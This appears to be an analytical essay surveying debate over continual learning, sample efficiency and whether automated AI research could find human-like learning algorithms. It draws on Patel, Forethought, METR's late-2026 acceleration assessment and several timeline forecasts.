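Some researchers think models can do without continual learning. Nathan Lambert, quoted in Transformer, calls it a distraction that AI researchers find irresistible. He expects larger systems with more context to become indistinguishable from people who learn on the job.

In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar case in reply to a 2025 essay by Patel. Patel had complained that a coding model would undo an improvement they had worked out together, because its summary of the session left out the reason for it. Mowshowitz suggested writing the reason in a comment next to the code, as people do. He thought that roughly ten such tricks together might solve most of the problem. He also pointed out that employers spend years training people, and that hardly anyone had put comparable effort into training a model for one job.

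Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks people mostly learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. A model could do the same with reinforcement learning. He thinks models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each result, but that these are differences of degree and are already shrinking.

Since then, ARC-AGI-3 scores have risen among models with only their own notes, which suggests that this side may be right about memory. The evidence is much weaker for judgement that takes people years to develop.

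The laboratories' own forecasts were more optimistic. In August 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said there was some evidence that continual learning was easier than it seemed. Transformer reports that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

Amodei's statement has held up reasonably well. Self-distillation, a fairly simple method, greatly reduced forgetting in small experiments. Douglas's prediction looks too optimistic as of early December 2026 if a satisfying solution means a model that updates its weights from each user's work. The examples Patel and Javed gave during the year were pooled updates to coding models, which change the model in the same way for every user. Douglas was closer to right if long context windows and good notes count as a solution, but most people who call continual learning unsolved already knew about those.

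In the 2025 essay, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person. In 2026 he described how a version of this might work by the end of 2027. A model would spend a week on a project with someone, who would then give it a thumbs up or down. After a thumbs up, the developer would distil what the model had learned into the weights that every user shares. In a reply to the 2025 essay, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave even odds of continual learning by the end of 2028. He largely agreed with Patel about how hard the problem was, but expected AI programmers to speed up the research needed to solve it.

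## Could AI researchers find a more efficient way to learn?

Kokotajlo's forecast depends on a broader argument that an AI good enough at AI research could discover how to learn as well as people do, even if it can't yet learn that well itself. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, from July 2026, describes how optimists expect this to happen. AI first takes over the programming and experiments at an AI company. Within months, it produces practice material for its successors and finds a learning algorithm as efficient as a person's. The resulting system then learns other work mostly from synthetic data, with a little human or real-world data to confirm that the algorithm works.

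If AI researchers found a more efficient way to learn, a developer would no longer need 1,000 times as many mergers as a banker sees. AI research also looks like a good place to start, because it happens on computers and many experiments are short. Experiments on data efficiency can be especially quick. Mandal and colleagues' 960 passes over 100 million tokens took about 10²¹ operations by the usual formula, which would take about seven hours on 100 chips that each manage 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

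### Where could data run short?

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines whether a shortage of data would block this route. It distinguishes three kinds of shortage. A developer may need a larger quantity of the data it already has, such as more programming tasks of the same difficulty. It may need higher quality, meaning better demonstrations of the same skills. Or it may lack coverage because its data leave out a skill. For example, a collection of finished financial spreadsheets doesn't show how anyone built them.

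Forethought thinks a lack of data could significantly delay AI in matching human AI researchers. Few records show good research judgement. If skills learned through reinforcement learning keep transferring poorly to other tasks, developers may have to record researchers' screens or build practice tasks for most parts of the job.

After that point, Forethought expects a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software faster and faster while the supply of computing power grows slowly. It doesn't expect the quantity of data to matter much, because software progress means getting the same ability from less computation and less data, and researchers can use the same dataset in every experiment.

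The argument is weakest on how much past software progress came from better learning algorithms. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel describes a study that compared datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that data explained more of the progress in pretraining. In his June essay, also published as *The sample efficiency black hole*, he doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years. He notes that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, which makes sense if data drive progress, because rivals can copy data through a model's public interface more easily than they can copy training tricks.

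Forethought accepts that better data may explain a large part of the measured gains. If it does, the historical trend is a poor guide to how soon AI could find a way to learn as efficiently as a person. Patel replies that the improvements in pretraining data came mainly from filtering and synthetic text, which require no expertise outside machine learning, so AI researchers could make similar improvements. That seems right for pretraining, but the argument doesn't cover the demonstrations that developers buy from lawyers and consultants.

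### Would a new algorithm work outside the laboratory?

Forethought distinguishes a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm trained networks that mastered each game. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, was designed to process text but is now also used to process images and sound and to control agents. An algorithm that AI discovers on digital tasks should therefore work on most other tasks too, even if a network it trains on digital tasks does not.

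Developers could check how well a learning algorithm transfers to new tasks as they develop it. They might develop one on mathematics and programming, test it on accounting software and online games, add a few real-world tasks, and repeat until they find one that transfers well.

However, AlphaZero and the transformer are famous partly because they carried over to new subjects, and other algorithms have hit limits. Q-learning, for example, works on short tasks but struggled with long ones in Park's experiments. An algorithm can work across many subjects and still fail on longer tasks, which testing it only on short tasks wouldn't reveal.

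Forethought also cites human learning, which evolved for life on the savanna but works for string theory too. AI companies, unlike evolution, can aim for this kind of transfer deliberately. But as Cotra's argument about evolution implies, natural selection acted on how well each learner did over a lifetime of months or years. Human learning is therefore impressive evidence of transfer between subjects, but it isn't an example of an algorithm that was selected on short tasks and then did well on long ones.

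The same difficulty affects the plan for collecting data afterwards. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in each job wore cameras and recorded their screens, AI would have 300 years of experience in that job within four months. But no single record would be longer than four months. Recordings of engineers at every stage of their careers would show how first-year and fifth-year engineers handle an outage, but not how an engineer improves between those stages. A very efficient learner might be able to work that out. For skills specific to one position, Forethought expects AI to follow the person who does the job, as an apprentice would, which takes longer.

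Forethought is optimistic about a more efficient learner because it sees several ways to get one. It is unsure whether better training from scratch will reach human efficiency, but it also expects large improvements in synthetic data and in-context learning. It thinks the improvements in in-context learning will probably need "neuralese", in which a model keeps its intermediate thoughts as lists of numbers instead of words, so that it can form new concepts during a job. AI researchers could also search for entirely different methods. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year of the software explosion, although companies might refuse to share their records.

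### Learning beyond human examples

Two problems remain during the explosion itself. Forethought calls one the human-quality ceiling, which is roughly the best data that developers can get from human experts and the things they have built. Filtering out bad web pages raises the average quality of the data towards this ceiling, as does paying former investment bankers to build financial models, which OpenAI has reportedly done. Neither method can produce examples better than the best human work.

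To go further, AI has to make better examples itself. It might think about a problem for a long time, then train its successor to reach the same answer quickly. This uses scarce computing power but can work because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Reinforcement learning already produces better-than-human data in some fields. Forethought adds that data in many areas are already close to the ceiling, so if progress there hasn't slowed, the ceiling probably has little effect.

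The other problem, the "paradigm tax", is that a technique AI invents will start with perhaps a few write-ups, whereas current models learned about the transformer from millions of tutorials, blog posts and programs that use it. People need far fewer examples to understand something new, so AI could match human researchers on existing methods and then fall behind them on its own inventions.

AI could write the missing tutorials, but this would cost money, and synthetic text is often less useful for training than human text. Early results from self-distillation are somewhat encouraging. Shenfeld and colleagues used it to teach a model about recent disasters from a small set of articles. But remembering facts about disasters is much easier than learning to design an unfamiliar kind of network.

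Forethought claims that both problems make every step of progress harder by about the same proportion, so if each step would otherwise have been shorter than the last, it still will be. It thinks the two problems are unlikely to more than double the length of an intelligence explosion.

This hypothetical example tests the claim. Without data problems, the first major advance takes 12 months, and each later one takes 70% as long as the one before. In the middle column, data problems make every advance take 50% longer. In the last column, they multiply the time by 1.5 for the first advance, 1.5² for the second, and so on.

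| Advance | No data problems | Constant handicap | Growing handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 months | 18.0 months | 18.0 months |
| Second | 8.4 | 12.6 | 18.9 |
| Third | 5.9 | 8.8 | 19.8 |
| Fourth | 4.1 | 6.2 | 20.8 |
| Fifth | 2.9 | 4.3 | 21.9 |
| Total | 33 | 50 | 99 |

With a constant handicap, Forethought is right that progress still accelerates. With a growing one, it slows down.

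The handicap could well grow at first. The first new technique will probably resemble today's networks, so much of the human writing will still help, but the third may have little in common with them. The handicap will stop growing once human writing no longer helps at all. Better sample efficiency, the goal of the research, would also reduce it. The claim is therefore more secure for the long run than for the first few advances, which a forecast for 2027 or 2028 depends on.

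Forethought also concedes that a shortage of computing power might block the explosion. Some algorithmic improvements work well only in models trained with more computation and data, and the software explosion would have to happen without much more of either.

### Can a poor learner invent a good one?

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) found it very implausible that automated researchers would discover the algorithm behind general intelligence while lacking learning abilities that children have. People have looked for that algorithm for most of a century. He compared running a million copies of such a researcher to a business that loses money on every sale and tries to make it up by selling more.

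He also thought the developers didn't expect AI researchers to discover human-like learning soon, because otherwise they wouldn't bother to train models to make a consultant's slides. This is weak evidence, since a company can sell those skills now and spend the income on research.

The main objection is too strong as a general rule, because an inventor doesn't need to have the ability it invents. Evolution produced children, who learn in ways that evolution can't, though it had hundreds of millions of years to do so. Whether AI could find a more efficient way to learn depends on how much searching the discovery requires and how many resources AI needs to test each idea.

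Patel had changed his mind by November 2026, when he wrote *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. The year's results in mathematics persuaded him that persistence and wide knowledge can take AI a long way, even without a talent for asking new questions. He thinks this style suits AI research better than mathematics, because a company cares whether a training recipe works and doesn't need a deep theory of why. As an example, he reports an argument by Sholto Douglas that researchers could have invented the transformer two years earlier. They had already identified attention as a useful mechanism before the 2017 paper introduced the design.

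The example supports Patel's new view if human-like learning is also a combination of known parts. According to Transformer, human-like learning will probably require a new paradigm, and AI has much less of a track record of inventing paradigms than of combining known parts.

Patel still thinks current models are poor learners. In his reply to critics, he says the models are worse than people at almost everything, and that a model able to solve a famous mathematics problem can't work as his video editor. But he no longer thinks models must become better learners before they can do AI research.

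### Does AI research need long experience?

Much of AI research has quick feedback. The standard measure for pretraining is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts unseen text. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that log perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. An agent can change how a small model is trained and see the effect on perplexity the same day.

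Perplexity doesn't measure how well a model learns a job. Patel proposes other checkable targets, such as how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen, or whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Cindy Wu, one of the critics he answers, objects that most of the difficulty is in choosing targets AI can't game. Recent results partly support her, because models that mastered the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 still fell short at real work.

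Researchers also need taste, a sense of which experiments are worth running, and people take years to develop it. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many forecasters now treat taste as the main thing human researchers still contribute.

Part of that judgement comes from slow feedback. Suppose a full-sized training run takes three months and a company does one at a time. A researcher would see 40 runs in a ten-year career, and a thousand AI copies at the same company would see the same 40. But the copies could read the records of every earlier run on their first day, and small runs often predict large ones well, as Khatri and colleagues found for reinforcement learning. AI research is therefore far quicker to learn from than running a company, but slower than one would expect from its many small experiments.

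Research on continual learning is the hardest part to speed up. To test whether a new algorithm can learn a real job over a year, a developer must either wait a year or trust a simulation. Testing many candidates at once helps less if each new design must build on the results of the last. Automated research would therefore make slow progress on an algorithm if the only known way to test it took years.

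Agents also still struggle with longer research tasks. Naam points out that between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than prominent forecasts implied.

### What has AI contributed so far?

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR reviewed internal data and interviewed staff from August to October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI use.

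Infobae also reports that METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. METR had little confidence in this, because its view of the obstacles changed several times during the review.

Faster progress doesn't show that AI has found more efficient learning algorithms. A company could get the same result by using AI to build practice tasks more quickly, and the index favours tasks that are easy to check. Outsiders can't tell which caused the speedup, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), explained that revealing what drives the speedup would help others go faster. He also said METR had found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its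 own.

### Forecasts in late 2026

The report had a large effect on forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point when a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human team working without AI. Even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of this before 2029 at only 50%. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

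Their main reason was that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, which had less than a 4% chance under their most aggressive model. Several of their methods extrapolate current trends and produce dates from early 2027 to mid-2028. These trends concern research ability and speed, so a separate argument is needed to show that efficient learning would follow. Kokotajlo offers one in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion with Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, where he says he expects data inefficiency to "melt away" once automated research speeds up progress.

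Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Mowshowitz is more cautious about AI researchers, and puts the chance of a superhuman one in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, predicts that models will become superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs within a few years. He thinks this will make experiments much easier without fundamentally changing the models, which would leave the learning problem largely unsolved.

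In the November debate, Erdil put the chance of a software explosion within three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil doubts there is enough evidence that AI could keep multiplying its own efficiency with fixed computing power and roughly fixed real-world data. His median estimate for full automation is 2040.

That is much earlier than he used to expect. In a 2025 Epoch AI podcast, Erdil and Barnett discussed his estimate of about 30 years for AI that could do any remote job. He argued that models had improved far less at long-term planning and adapting plans than at mathematics. He also thought abilities nearly everyone shares tend to be harder for machines, because evolution has had longer to refine them. Learning from little experience seems to be one of those abilities.

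Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, by some point in 2027. Some of those games take a person hundreds of hours to beat. If a system learned one of them in about as many hours of play, without training on similar games, that would be far better evidence of human-like learning than success at seven-minute puzzles.
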